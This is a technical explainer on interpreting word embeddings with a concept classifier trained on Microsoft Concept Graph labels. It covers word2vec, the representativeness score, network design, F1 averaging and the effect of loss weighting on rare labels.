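# Reading Word Embeddings with a Classifier Trained on Named Concepts

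## Word vectors, concept lists and the classifier between them

A word embedding, or word vector, is a list of real numbers that represents a word. Programs learn the numbers from large collections of text, and a typical list has between 50 and 1,000 of them. Language models, translation systems and text classifiers use embeddings because words with related meanings tend to get similar numbers. However, a person can't tell what any single number means. For example, no number in the list for "chair" is recognisably about furniture.

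In *Neural Vector Conceptualization for Word Vector Space Interpretation*, Schwarzenberg, Raithel and Harbecke (2019) trained a small neural network that takes a word vector as input and scores every concept on a fixed list, such as "furniture", "seat" or "animal". They called the method neural vector conceptualization. How much a high score for "furniture" reveals about the embedding depends on what information the vector gained in training and what the network added.

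### How word2vec learns a vector from contexts

Word2vec is a software package from Google. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced its skip-gram model, which takes each word of a text in turn and predicts the words around it. A full prediction needs a sum over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 words or more. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) replaced full prediction with a yes-or-no task that needs less computation, which is to decide whether a pair of words occurred together in the text or came from a random draw.

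Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, follow one training step through the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam". The program stores two vectors for each word, one for the word as a target (w) and one for the word as a context (c). All of them start as random numbers. With "apricot" as the target and a window of two words on each side, "jam" is a true context word. The program also draws a few noise words, say "Tolstoy" and "matrix". For each pair it computes the dot product c·w, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then turns the dot product into a probability between 0 and 1 that the pair is genuine. The loss for this step is

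−[log σ(c_jam·w) + log σ(−c_Tolstoy·w) + log σ(−c_matrix·w)]

and reducing it moves "apricot" a little towards the context vector of "jam" and away from those of "Tolstoy" and "matrix". A pair that the program already gets right hardly moves anything. The noise words are essential. Without them, as Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, point out, the program could reach a near-perfect score by giving every word the same vector, with a dot product of about 40.

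Similar words end up close together because training pulls them towards the same context vectors. "Apricot" and "peach", for example, both occur near "jam", "ripe" and "tree". Goldberg and Levy offer this explanation but call it "very hand-wavy". A firmer one starts from a 2014 theorem, which *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) builds on. If the vectors had enough dimensions, the best dot product for each pair of word and context vectors would be the pair's pointwise mutual information, up to a constant set by the training options. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would by chance. Two words with identical co-occurrence patterns would then need the same dot product with every context vector and so, barring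 degenerate cases, the same vector. Real vectors have far too few dimensions for an exact fit, so training has to compress. Karkada and colleagues solved a close approximation of word2vec exactly and found that it learns one direction of the space at a time, starting with those that account for most of the co-occurrence pattern.

Word2vec embeddings are static, meaning that a word has one vector everywhere: "mouse" the rodent and "mouse" the device share theirs. (A contextual embedding gives each occurrence its own.)

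### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how alike two vectors are, is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

If "chair" has the vector (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) and "stool" has (0.6, −0.4, 0.5), their dot product is 0.83 and their cosine is about 0.96. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates changes "chair" to (0.5, 0.8, 0.3) and "stool" to (0.4, 0.6, 0.5). The dot product, lengths and cosine stay the same, but the second coordinate of "chair" goes from −0.5 to 0.8. The word2vec loss depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so rotating the target and context vectors together leaves it unchanged. The objective therefore doesn't determine the axes,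 and *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes each training run as randomly oriented.

Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that one can apply any invertible linear map, not just a rotation, to the word vectors, undo it in the context vectors, and get an equally good solution. Stretching one axis is such a map, and unlike a rotation, it changes cosines. So the similarity between words depends partly on which of many equally good solutions the training happened to reach.

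Directions in the space can still be meaningful, and a concept can be present without having a coordinate to itself. When Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec on Wikipedia, the three directions along which the vectors varied most matched biography, government and geography, but the hundredth had no evident theme. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) shows how much the choice of axes matters. The words "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine of 0.485 on either of two sets of axes. One set comes from independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, and a few interpretable components there account for most of the cosine. The other set is ordered by variance, and the same cosine is the sum of many smaller contributions with no clear meaning.

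### Reading neighbours and reading dimensions

The simplest way to interpret a vector is to list the words whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. GloVe, for example, is another static embedding, fitted to co-occurrence counts for a whole corpus. Jurafsky and Martin report that the seven words nearest to "frog" in one set of GloVe vectors are frogs, toad, litoria, leptodactylidae, rana, lizard and eleutherodactylus. A person who knows some zoology will gather from this list that a frog is an amphibian, but the list doesn't include the word "amphibian".

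Neighbour lists also depend on settings that have little to do with the word. The nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale, with a window of two words on each side, but "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy" with a window of five. So closeness may mean being the same kind of thing or only belonging to the same subject. The lists also change between training runs, and rotation can't be the cause because it would leave every list intact. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) measures this change by the overlap between a word's ten nearest neighbours in two spaces. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) compares ten models pair by pair and finds that word2vec varies most within the first 20 neighbours, which are the ones people read.

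Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, tried to attach concepts to individual dimensions. They built a dataset called SEMCAT from educational word lists. It contains 6,559 different words in 110 categories, such as "sciences", "car" and "cooking", with an average of 91 words per category. Their vectors were 300-dimensional GloVe embeddings trained on English Wikipedia. For every dimension and category, they compared the values of the category's words with those of the rest of the 50,000-word vocabulary, using the Bhattacharyya distance, which grows when two sets of values differ in average or in spread. This gave a 300-by-110 table of weights. Dimension 2 was associated mostly with "sciences", dimension 45 with housing, rooms and sciences, and dimension 6 weakly with many categories. To score a word on the 110 categories, they normalised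 the weights, gave them signs, and multiplied the word's standardised vector by them.

To grade readability, they found the category that best matched the words at either extreme of each dimension and took the percentage of that category's words found there. The average was 5.1% for random vectors, 12.0% for GloVe and 71.3% for the mapped space, so GloVe's axes are only a little more readable than noise. The 71.3% overstates the mapped space's readability, because they used the same categories to build the new dimensions and to grade them. In a fairer test, they held back 40% of each category's words, and the weights still retrieved the unseen words better than the category's average vector did. A second GloVe run produced much the same pattern once they ignored the order of the dimensions, so a label such as "dimension 2 is about science" applies only to one run.

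*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) shows a limit to how much rotating the space can make its axes readable. Its measure of a dimension's interpretability is high when words with large values there are also similar to one another overall. The total across dimensions is the same after any rotation, so some axes can become clearer only if others become less clear.

### From d numbers to one score per concept

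Schwarzenberg and colleagues object to Şenel's mapping because it is linear. In dimension 133 of Şenel's data, for example, car words and the whole vocabulary have almost the same average (−0.08 and −0.04), but the car words lie in a narrower band, with a standard deviation of 0.15 against 0.35 for the whole vocabulary. The distance formula gives a weight of about 0.16, nearly all of it due to the narrow band. The mapping then multiplies each word's value by the negative of this weight. A word therefore scores higher for "car" the further it falls below average, even well outside the car words' band, which a network with a hidden layer can represent.

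The classifier is a function f that takes a word vector of d numbers and returns |C| numbers, one for each concept in the list C. Its target for each training word is a multi-hot label, a vector with a 1 for each concept that applies to the word and a 0 for every other concept. With the list (furniture, seat, room, animal), the label for "chair" is (1, 1, 0, 0).

A feed-forward network passes its input through successive layers without loops. Take the vector (0.8, −0.5, 0.3) for "chair" and a hidden layer of three units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result with zero:

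- Unit 1: 2(0.8) − 1(−0.5) + 1(0.3) − 0.4 = 2.0
- Unit 2: −1(0.8) + 1(−0.5) + 2(0.3) + 0.2 = −0.5, which becomes 0
- Unit 3: 0(0.8) − 2(−0.5) + 1(0.3) − 0.3 = 1.0

The hidden layer outputs (2, 0, 1). Each concept has its own bias and three weights, one for each of these numbers, and a sigmoid turns the weighted sum plus the bias into the concept's score.

| Concept | Label | Weighted sum plus bias | Score |
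|---|---|---|---|
| furniture | 1 | 1.5(2) − 1(0) + 0.5(1) − 1.5 = 2.0 | 0.88 |
| seat | 1 | 0.5(2) + 0(0) + 1(1) − 1.0 = 1.0 | 0.73 |
| room | 0 | 1(2) + 0.5(0) − 0.5(1) − 1.1 = 0.4 | 0.60 |
| animal | 0 | −1(2) + 2(0) + 0(1) + 0 = −2.0 | 0.12 |

The four scores together form the activation profile of "chair". They add up to 2.33 rather than 1 because each sigmoid works separately, so a word can score high on several concepts or on none. Training adjusts the weights and biases to bring the scores closer to the labels. The method doesn't need the axes of the word vectors to be individually interpretable, because rotating every vector and making the matching rotation to the first layer's weights leaves the outputs unchanged.

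### Precision, recall and F1

We need a threshold to count right and wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the network assigns furniture, seat and room to "chair". Precision is the share of assigned concepts that are correct, here 2/3. Recall is the share of correct concepts that the network assigned, here 2/2, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.8. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a network can't get a high F1 by assigning every concept to every word.

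With more than one test word, there are several ways to average. For example, the test set might also include "sofa" (furniture, seat), "kitchen" (room) and "horse" (animal), and the network might assign only furniture to "sofa", only room to "kitchen" and nothing to "horse". Support is the number of test words that truly fall under a concept.

| Concept | Support | Correct | False | Missed | F1 |
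|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| furniture | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| seat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| room | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| animal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Micro-averaging pools the counts across concepts before computing precision and recall. With 4 correct assignments, 1 false and 2 missed, precision is 4/5, recall is 4/6 and micro-averaged F1 is 0.73. Support-weighted F1 is the average of the last column, weighted by support, which is 0.67. The gap can be much larger. Falsely assigning a concept that no test word falls under lowers micro-averaged F1 but doesn't change support-weighted F1, because that concept's weight is zero. Schwarzenberg and colleagues use support-weighted F1, so their scores aren't directly comparable with micro-averaged scores from elsewhere.

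### What a correct score leaves open

A good F1 on words that the network never saw in training shows that it can predict the labels from the vectors, but not how it does so. The score of 0.73 for "seat" may reflect information in the vector for "chair" that comes from sentences about sitting. Or the vector may contain little more than closeness to "stool" and "bench", and the training labels supplied the information that these words share a concept. The network may also have learned a correlated category. If most of the furniture in the training list is for sitting on, a network that detects furniture will be right about "seat" most of the time.

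Şenel's category scores show a hint of that last problem, since "soldier" scored high in "weapons" and "pirate", two SEMCAT categories that don't include the word. The possible explanations all predict the same correct answer for "chair", so a test has to use words for which their predictions differ. A wardrobe is furniture that people don't sit on, so a network that has only learned to detect furniture will wrongly give "wardrobe" a high score for "seat".

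## Building a concept reader from the Microsoft Concept Graph

The network needs tens of thousands of words whose concepts are already known. Labelling that many by hand would take a long time, so Schwarzenberg and colleagues took their labels from the Microsoft Concept Graph, a database released in 2016. It consists of is-a relations, each placing an instance (a word or phrase such as "chair") under a concept (such as "furniture"). They give its size as 5.38 million concepts, 12.5 million instances and 85.1 million relations. They chose it partly for its size and partly because they could use its counts to calculate how well an instance and a concept represent each other.

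### How Probase collected its relations

The graph comes from Probase, a Microsoft research project that extracted is-a relations from web pages. *Probase* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that searches for six kinds of phrase, known as Hearst patterns. For example, "tropical countries such as Singapore" is evidence that Singapore is a tropical country, and "Japan, China and other countries" is evidence that Japan and China are countries. The program counts how often it finds each relation.

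A phrase like "animals other than dogs such as cats" could mean that cats are animals or that cats are dogs. In the first round the program has no data for choosing between them, so it skips the sentence. In later rounds it compares the two readings using the pairs it has collected. "Animals such as cats" is much more common on the web than "dogs such as cats", so it chooses animals. If the phrase is "domestic animals" and the program has no record of cats under that phrase, it drops the adjective and checks "animals". The program stops when a round produces no new pairs. Wu and colleagues ran this on 1.68 billion web pages and ended up with 2.65 million concepts, about half as many as in the later public release.

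People checked up to 50 random entries for each of 40 concepts and found 92.8% correct. Microsoft's *Probase* project page lists rates of 96% for actors, 88% for films and 84% for cities. Overall accuracy fell from 97.3% as the rounds went on, because mistakes in early rounds influence later ones. For example, once the program has counted "dogs such as cats" often enough, it may read "non-caged animals other than dogs such as cats, wolves, fish" as evidence that wolves and fish are dogs. According to the manual, Microsoft's *Probase* (2016), a stored pair means only that the program found some evidence for it, not that it is true.

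Words with several meanings are a second source of noise. The public graph identifies each entry by its lowercase spelling, so "china" the country and "china" the porcelain share one entry. Word2vec's static vectors can also combine several meanings, but the dominant meaning may differ from the one in the graph. The experiment's word2vec vectors were trained on news text, where the porcelain meaning is probably rare.

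### Is the graph still available?

Netzschleuder, an online catalogue of network datasets, still offers a copy of the Microsoft Concept Graph for download. Its entry, *microsoft_concept* (2020), links to Microsoft's own download page only through an archived copy from January 2022. A post about a 2018 competition on the blog of ConceptNet, a competing knowledge base, had said that the graph "was recently shut down". That may have been premature or temporary, because the code that Schwarzenberg and colleagues published the following year still directed users to Microsoft's page. The code's page, DFKI-NLP's *Neural Vector Conceptualization (NVC)*, also offers a processed copy of the data, so repeating the experiment doesn't depend on Microsoft.

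The public file is smaller than the figures above suggest. Netzschleuder lists the same numbers of concepts and instances, but 33.4 million relations instead of 85.1 million. The larger figure may describe a fuller version that Microsoft did not release, or it may come from a different way of counting. With 33.4 million relations, a concept has about six instances on average, so most of the 5.38 million concepts have far too few instances to train a classifier.

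### Basic-level concepts

A wood frog is a frog, an amphibian, an animal and a thing, but most people would call it a frog. In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and colleagues introduced the term "basic level" for this preferred level of description. People perform tasks such as naming and recognising things faster and more accurately at the basic level than at the levels above and below it. Psychologists have identified only dozens of basic-level concepts by experiment, so anyone who wants them for a whole vocabulary has to estimate them another way.

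Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *An Inference Approach to Basic Level of Categorization*, proposed estimating them from the counts in Probase. Their score for an instance i and a concept c is

rep(i,c) = P(c|i) · P(i|c)

where "rep" is short for representativeness. P(c|i) is the share of i's mentions that place it under c. If the patterns caught "chair" 1,000 times, and 300 of those called it furniture, then P(furniture|chair) is 0.3. P(i|c) is the share of c's mentions that name i. If the patterns caught 6,000 examples of furniture, and the same 300 were chairs, then P(chair|furniture) is 0.05. The score is the product, 0.015.

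Suppose we pick a random mention of "chair" and note its concept, then pick a random mention of that concept and note its instance. The score for "chair" and "furniture" is the probability that the concept is "furniture" and the instance is "chair".

Both factors are necessary, because P(c|i) alone favours very general concepts, such as item or thing, which people apply to almost anything, and P(i|c) alone favours very narrow ones. *How to Make a Semantic Network Probabilistic* (2016), from the same group, gives the example of a concept called "microsoft's smaller and nimble rival", which Probase recorded once, for Apple. P(i|c) for Apple is therefore 1, although the concept is useless for describing anything else.

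### Deriving the score from pointwise mutual information

The formula has a second form, which shows how it balances the two tendencies. By the definition of conditional probability, P(c|i) = P(i,c)/P(i) and P(i|c) = P(i,c)/P(c), where P(i,c) is the share of all mentions in the database that pair i with c. Multiplying them gives

rep(i,c) = P(i,c)² / [P(i)P(c)]

Splitting off one factor of P(i,c) and taking logarithms gives

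log rep(i,c) = log [P(i,c) / (P(i)P(c))] + log P(i,c) = PMI(i,c) + log P(i,c)

PMI is pointwise mutual information, which also appears in the theory of word2vec, but here it is computed between an instance and a concept instead of between two words. For a fixed instance, PMI ranks concepts in the same order as P(i|c), so it favours narrow concepts. The other term, log P(i,c), depends only on how often the pair occurs, so it favours general ones.

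Suppose the database contains 40 million mentions in total, 1,000 of them of "chair". With invented counts for three concepts and natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Concept | Mentions with "chair" | All mentions of the concept | PMI | log P(i,c) | log rep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| thing | 400 | 4,000,000 | 1.39 | −11.51 | −10.13 |
| furniture | 300 | 6,000 | 7.60 | −11.80 | −4.20 |
| folding furniture | 5 | 10 | 9.90 | −15.90 | −5.99 |

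"Furniture" has the highest sum of log P(i,c) and PMI, although "thing" has the highest log P(i,c) and "folding furniture" has the highest PMI. Compared with "thing", "furniture" has a slightly lower log P(i,c), since 300 mentions are nearly as many as 400, but a much higher PMI, because a random mention of furniture is 500 times as likely to be a chair as a random mention of a thing.

The score is also higher for typical instances of a concept than for atypical ones. Wang and colleagues report that "chicken" occurs 7,084 times in Probase and "robin" only 537 times, but that "robin" appears under "bird" 279 times and "chicken" only 130 times. The total for "bird" cancels out in the comparison, so robin's score for "bird" is (279²/537) ÷ (130²/7,084), or about 61, times chicken's. Schwarzenberg and colleagues report that in the public graph "chair" is a few thousand times more representative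 of "furniture" than "car" is.

In Rosch's experiments, "chair" was at the basic level and "furniture" was one level above it. The score can find "frog" for "wood frog", but for a word that already names a basic-level concept, such as "chair", it can only find a useful concept above it. The score measures how people write lists on web pages, which is related to the basic level, but Rosch measured speed and accuracy.

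Wang and colleagues tested the score on 26 popular search terms, grading 1,683 pairs of term and concept by hand. For "bluetooth", they graded "wireless communication protocol" as an excellent match, "accessory" as slightly too general and "feature" as much too general. Overall, rep picked better concepts than the alternatives computed from raw counts. When the researchers added a small constant to every count and tuned its size, P(i|c) did better than rep on lists of two or more concepts, but rep was still best at choosing a single concept. This is reasonable evidence that rep ranks the concepts of a well-known word sensibly. Schwarzenberg and colleagues instead apply one cutoff to all words and keep every concept above it, and the test doesn't show that a score of, say, −8 means the same thing for a common word as for a rare one.

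### What the filter keeps

Schwarzenberg and colleagues kept a concept only if at least 100 of its instances had a rep value of at least −10. Rep is a product of two probabilities and can't be negative, so the cutoff must apply to its logarithm. They don't give the base, but the natural logarithm seems most likely, since a cutoff of −10 in base 10 would include nearly every instance-concept pair and probably leave far more concepts than they report. With natural logarithms, rep has to be at least 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000.

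In the invented example, "thing" fails the rep cutoff for "chair", and the other two concepts pass. "Folding furniture" then fails the 100-instance minimum, because a concept with ten mentions can't have 100 instances. The cutoff tends to remove pairs that are too general, and the minimum removes concepts that are too narrow.

The cutoff excludes many members of large concepts. Probase listed 85,391 companies in 2012, so the average company received 1/85,391 of the concept's mentions. That is below 1/22,000, so the average company would fail the cutoff even if it were only ever mentioned as a company. Only companies that people often give as examples would get the label.

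The cutoff is lenient for rare words. If the patterns matched a word only once, under "island", then P(island|word) is 1. With 5,000 mentions of islands in total, rep is 1/5,000. Its logarithm is −8.5, so the word passes, even if that single match was an error. The filter therefore doesn't reliably remove Probase's errors, and Schwarzenberg and colleagues don't report checking a sample of the remaining labels by hand.

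After filtering, 637 concepts remained, with 184 instances each on average and 524 negative examples for every positive one. They don't give the number of words in the dataset, but one can estimate it from these figures:

- The number of positive labels is 637 × 184, or about 117,200.
- Every word has 637 places in its label, and one place in 525 holds a 1, so a word has 637/525, or about 1.2, concepts on average.
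- The number of words is therefore about 117,200/1.2133, or 96,600.

The estimate of 1.2 concepts per word is more certain than the number of words, because it depends only on the number of concepts and the imbalance. The test set was a random 10% of the data and contained 9,766 positive labels, so the full data probably had about 97,700 positive labels rather than 117,200, and about 80,500 words. The average of 184 may include instances that have no word2vec vector, but this is a guess. Schwarzenberg and colleagues mention that they sometimes had to modify the graph's instances to find them in word2vec's vocabulary.

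An average of 1.2 concepts per word is low, given that the method's standard example, a chair, has two: furniture and seat. Every word in the dataset probably has at least one concept, given how they built it. If so, at least 79% of the words have exactly one, and the multi-hot labels mostly just pick one concept out of 637.

The filtering also weakens the case for choosing the Microsoft graph for its size, since it kept 637 concepts, about one in every 8,400. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, Freebase, a database built by a community of volunteers, had 1,450 concepts, and WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word relations, had 25,229. Either could have supplied a longer list, although many of their concepts would also have had too few usable words. The better reason for choosing the Microsoft graph is its counts, which can be used to decide how strongly a word belongs to a concept.

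### Choosing the network

The word vectors were 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Each training example pairs one vector with a label of 637 ones and zeros, so the network has 300 inputs and 637 outputs. Schwarzenberg and colleagues describe it as a "three-layer" fully connected network, a feed-forward network in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. They trained it with a cross-entropy loss and very light regularisation.

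The paper doesn't give the sizes of the hidden layers or their activation function. "Three-layer" is ambiguous, since it means one hidden layer if the input counts as a layer and two if it doesn't. The published code includes the trained network, so one can rerun the experiment without knowing these details. A network with one hidden layer of h units would need 300h weights and h biases to process the vector, and 637h weights and 637 biases to produce the scores. With 300 hidden units, it would have about 282,000 weights and biases in total, more than twice the number of positive labels.

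Schwarzenberg and colleagues gave reasons for rejecting several other kinds of network but reported no comparison with them. They ruled out recurrent networks and Transformers because they saw no sequence in the task.

For recurrent networks this is a good argument. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a summary forward, which suits sentences, but the 300 numbers in a word vector have no natural order. Shuffling the coordinates of all the vectors in the same way would leave every cosine similarity unchanged. A network that reads them from first to last would therefore depend on a meaningless order.

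The argument is weaker for Transformers, the networks behind current language models. Attention, a Transformer's central operation, computes a weighted average over a set of items and doesn't depend on their order unless the designer encodes it. A designer could therefore treat the 300 coordinates as 300 items, each with a tag to identify it, and the lack of a sequence doesn't show that this would work badly. A designer could also treat the whole word vector as a single item. The weight on that item would always be 1, so attention would reduce to a linear map. The rest of the Transformer is essentially a feed-forward network, so using a plain feed-forward network instead would lose very little.

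Convolutional networks slide a small set of weights, called a filter, along the input and apply the same weights at each position. This makes sense for images, because neighbouring pixels are related and an edge looks much the same anywhere. Take the three-number vector for "chair" from earlier, (0.8, −0.5, 0.3), and a filter with two weights, a and b. The filter computes 0.8a − 0.5b at the first position and −0.5a + 0.3b at the second. The order of the coordinates is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the same two weights to be useful at both positions. Schwarzenberg and colleagues reject small filters for this reason. The shuffling argument supports them, since a fully connected network, unlike a small filter, can undo a shuffle by reordering its first layer's weights.

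They add that any convolutional network whose receptive field (the part of the input that affects a given unit) covers the whole vector is equivalent to a fully connected one. This is true of a single filter with the same length as the input. For example, a filter with weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3 fits the vector (a, b, c) in only one position and computes 0.8a − 0.5b + 0.3c, which is what a unit in a fully connected layer computes before adding its bias. But a stack of small filters can also cover the whole input, because the receptive field grows with each layer. Such a stack reuses its weights, so it can represent only some of the functions that a fully connected network can, and the two aren't equivalent. Their conclusion still holds, because reusing weights would be a handicap here.

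All these arguments are about which kind of network to use, and none is evidence that the task needs hidden layers. The natural comparison would be a linear classifier, which connects the 300 inputs directly to the 637 sigmoids. It has 300 × 637 weights and 637 biases, or about 192,000 parameters. Schwarzenberg and colleagues criticise Şenel's mapping for being linear, but they don't report how a linear classifier scores on their own data, so it isn't clear how much of their network's performance depends on non-linear relations between vectors and concepts.

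They also suggest that their method reads vectors much as a neural language-processing system would, because it is itself a neural network. The comparison is loosely true, since many text classifiers also pass word vectors through fully connected layers. But a network's weights depend on its training task, and there is no reason to expect a translation system to learn the 637 distinctions that this network learned.

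### What the list decides in advance

The network can only score the 637 concepts on its list. If "amphibian" isn't one of them, the vector for "frog" may score high on a related concept, such as "animal" if that is listed, or low on everything, however much information about amphibians it contains. Low scores on every concept can therefore mean either that the vector carries little information a classifier can use or that it carries information about a concept missing from the list.

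The origin of the graph restricts the list to certain kinds of concept. According to Microsoft's manual, Probase's concepts are all noun phrases, so it reduces "Japan invaded China" to "Asian countries", ignoring the verb. A list drawn from it leaves out grammatical features such as past tense, and also properties such as "dangerous" unless people turn them into noun phrases and give examples. The minimum of 100 instances also favours categories with many well-known members, such as "province", "island", "composer" and "salad", which are all on the list.

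Some of the concepts that passed are odd, such as "great", "finding" and "filling". "Great" probably comes from phrases like "jazz greats such as Miles Davis". The list also has separate entries for "location" and "locality", and for "dish" and "meal". Wang and colleagues grouped such overlapping concepts into clusters for some of their work, but Schwarzenberg and colleagues gave each concept its own output. If the graph places a food under "dish" but not under "meal", training treats a high score for "meal" as an error. Some of the zeros in the labels are wrong in this way, so the choice of concepts affects what the network learns about those on the list.

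The choice of list matters even more when the network reads another language. In *Cross-lingual Neural Vector Conceptualization*, Raithel and Schwarzenberg (2019) point out that only a few languages have a concept database large enough for training. They trained a network on a language that has one, then applied it without further training to another language whose word vectors had been aligned with the first, so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. Their *cross_nvc* code does this for English and Chinese, with the same minimum of 100 instances. The network activates meaningful concepts for the new vectors, but these are still the concepts of English-language web pages. The network has no output for a category that Chinese speakers commonly use and English speakers don't.

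## Loss, class weights, regularisation and thresholds when labels are rare

The labels for the 637-concept network contain 524 zeros for every 1. A network that always outputs 0 is therefore right 99.8% of the time, but its recall and F1 are both 0 because it never finds a concept. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, and the choice of loss affects what an output of, say, 0.3 means and which threshold makes sense.

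### Binary cross-entropy

The standard loss for independent sigmoids is binary cross-entropy. For one concept with label y and output p, it is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The loss for each concept is −ln p when the concept applies to the word and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. The loss for a word is the sum over all concepts.

In the earlier example, the network gave "chair" scores of 0.88 for furniture, 0.73 for seat, 0.60 for room and 0.12 for animal. The labels are 1 for furniture and seat and 0 for room and animal. The four losses are 0.13, 0.31, 0.91 and 0.13, so "room" accounts for more than half of the total of 1.48. The derivative of the loss with respect to a concept's weighted sum is p − y, the score minus the label. This is 0.60 for "room" and −0.27 for "seat", so a training step pushes the sum for "room" down more strongly than it pushes the sum for "seat" up.

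When labels are rare, the network first learns to give low outputs for every concept. An untrained network typically gives outputs near 0.5, which makes the loss about 442 per word (637 × 0.693). On average, 1.2 labels push outputs up and 636 push them down, all equally hard, so nearly all outputs fall. If the network ignored its input and gave every concept the same output, that output would stop falling at 1/525, where the upward push from each positive label (524/525) balances the combined downward push from 524 negatives (1/525 each). The loss would then be about 8.8 per word, 98% lower than at the start, although the network still couldn't distinguish one word from another. Anything it learns from the word vectors can only reduce the remaining 2%.

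### What a class weight does to the output

A common remedy is to multiply the loss for positive labels by a class weight w. With w = 524, the positives and negatives carry the same total weight.

Suppose the network can't distinguish between the words in some group, and a concept applies to a fraction q of them. We can call q the true probability of the concept, given what the network can detect. The average loss for an output p is

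L(p) = −wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives wq/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), and solving for p gives

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q)

With w = 1, this is just q, so unweighted binary cross-entropy rewards honest probabilities. With w = 524, it gives much higher values:

| True probability q | Best output with w = 1 | Best output with w = 524 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| 1/525 | 0.0019 | 0.50 |
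| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

A concept that applies to one word in ten gets an output of 0.98, which a reader would easily mistake for near certainty. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) plots the same function for a weight of 99 and notes that a high output is then optimal unless the probability is very low.

The distortion is reversible. Solving the formula for q gives

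q = p / [p + w(1 − p)]

so with w = 524, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a true probability of only 0.017. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) extends this correction to other losses, as long as the best output is an invertible function of the true probability. In its own application, the corrected scores looked roughly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 30% happened about 30% of the time.

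In terms of odds, the formula is p/(1 − p) = w · q/(1 − q), so the weight multiplies the odds by 524. In a sigmoid network, this is the same as adding ln 524, or about 6.26, to each concept's bias. One could train without weights, add 6.26 to the biases afterwards and get the same ideal outputs. One could also train without weights, leave the biases alone and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 1/525. For any one concept, all three procedures rank the words in the same order and pick out the same words, so the weight moves the threshold without adding information about which words belong to the concept.

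This argument assumes that the network reaches the best output for every group of words, which real networks don't do. A weight changes which errors the network corrects first, so it can affect what a small or briefly trained network learns. Weighting may help with rare concepts, but it also magnifies the effect of wrong labels. If Probase's patterns placed a word under "island" by mistake, a weight of 524 gives that error as much influence as 524 correct zeros.

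### Focal and asymmetric losses

Focal loss handles the large number of negatives by shrinking the loss on examples that the network already gets right. *Probabilistic losses*, a documentation page for the neural-network library Keras, gives the factor as (1 − p)^γ for positives and p^γ for negatives, where p is the network's output and γ is 2 by default. For an output of 1/525, the factor is about 0.0000036 if the label is negative, so the loss nearly disappears, and 0.996 if the label is positive, so the loss hardly changes.

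Focal loss, like a class weight, changes what the outputs mean, so a reader who treats them as probabilities will overestimate how likely rare concepts are. For example, if a vector contains no information about a concept with frequency 1/525, the output that minimises the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is about 0.09, almost 50 times the true probability.

Focal loss can also increase the influence of wrong labels. In a Keras example with four outputs, one output is 0.95 for a label of 0. It accounts for 86% of the ordinary binary cross-entropy and 98% of the focal loss. This is useful if the label is right, but some of the zeros taken from the Microsoft graph are wrong. When the network gives a high score to a concept whose label is missing, focal loss pushes it more strongly to lower a correct score.

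Asymmetric loss uses a larger γ for negatives than for positives, so it discounts easy negatives heavily without discounting the few positives. Some versions ignore a negative once its output is below a small margin. This helps with the imbalance, but a confident score on a missing label still counts as a serious error unless the designer adds a separate rule for such cases.

### Categorical cross-entropy on independent sigmoids

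Schwarzenberg and colleagues report training independent sigmoid outputs with categorical cross-entropy, which is unusual. Keydana's *Winner takes all* (2018) gives the usual pairings as sigmoid with binary cross-entropy and softmax with categorical cross-entropy. Softmax turns a set of weighted sums into positive numbers that add up to 1. It suits tasks with exactly one right answer, because raising one output lowers the others.

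Categorical cross-entropy is

−Σ y_i ln p_i

where the sum runs over all concepts. Only the concepts with a label of 1 contribute. With softmax this is enough, because the right concept can only approach 1 if the wrong ones approach 0. Independent sigmoids have no such link. For "chair", the loss depends only on the scores for "furniture" and "seat", and a score of 1 for "animal" costs nothing. Taken literally, the loss reaches its minimum of zero when the network gives every word a 1 for every concept.

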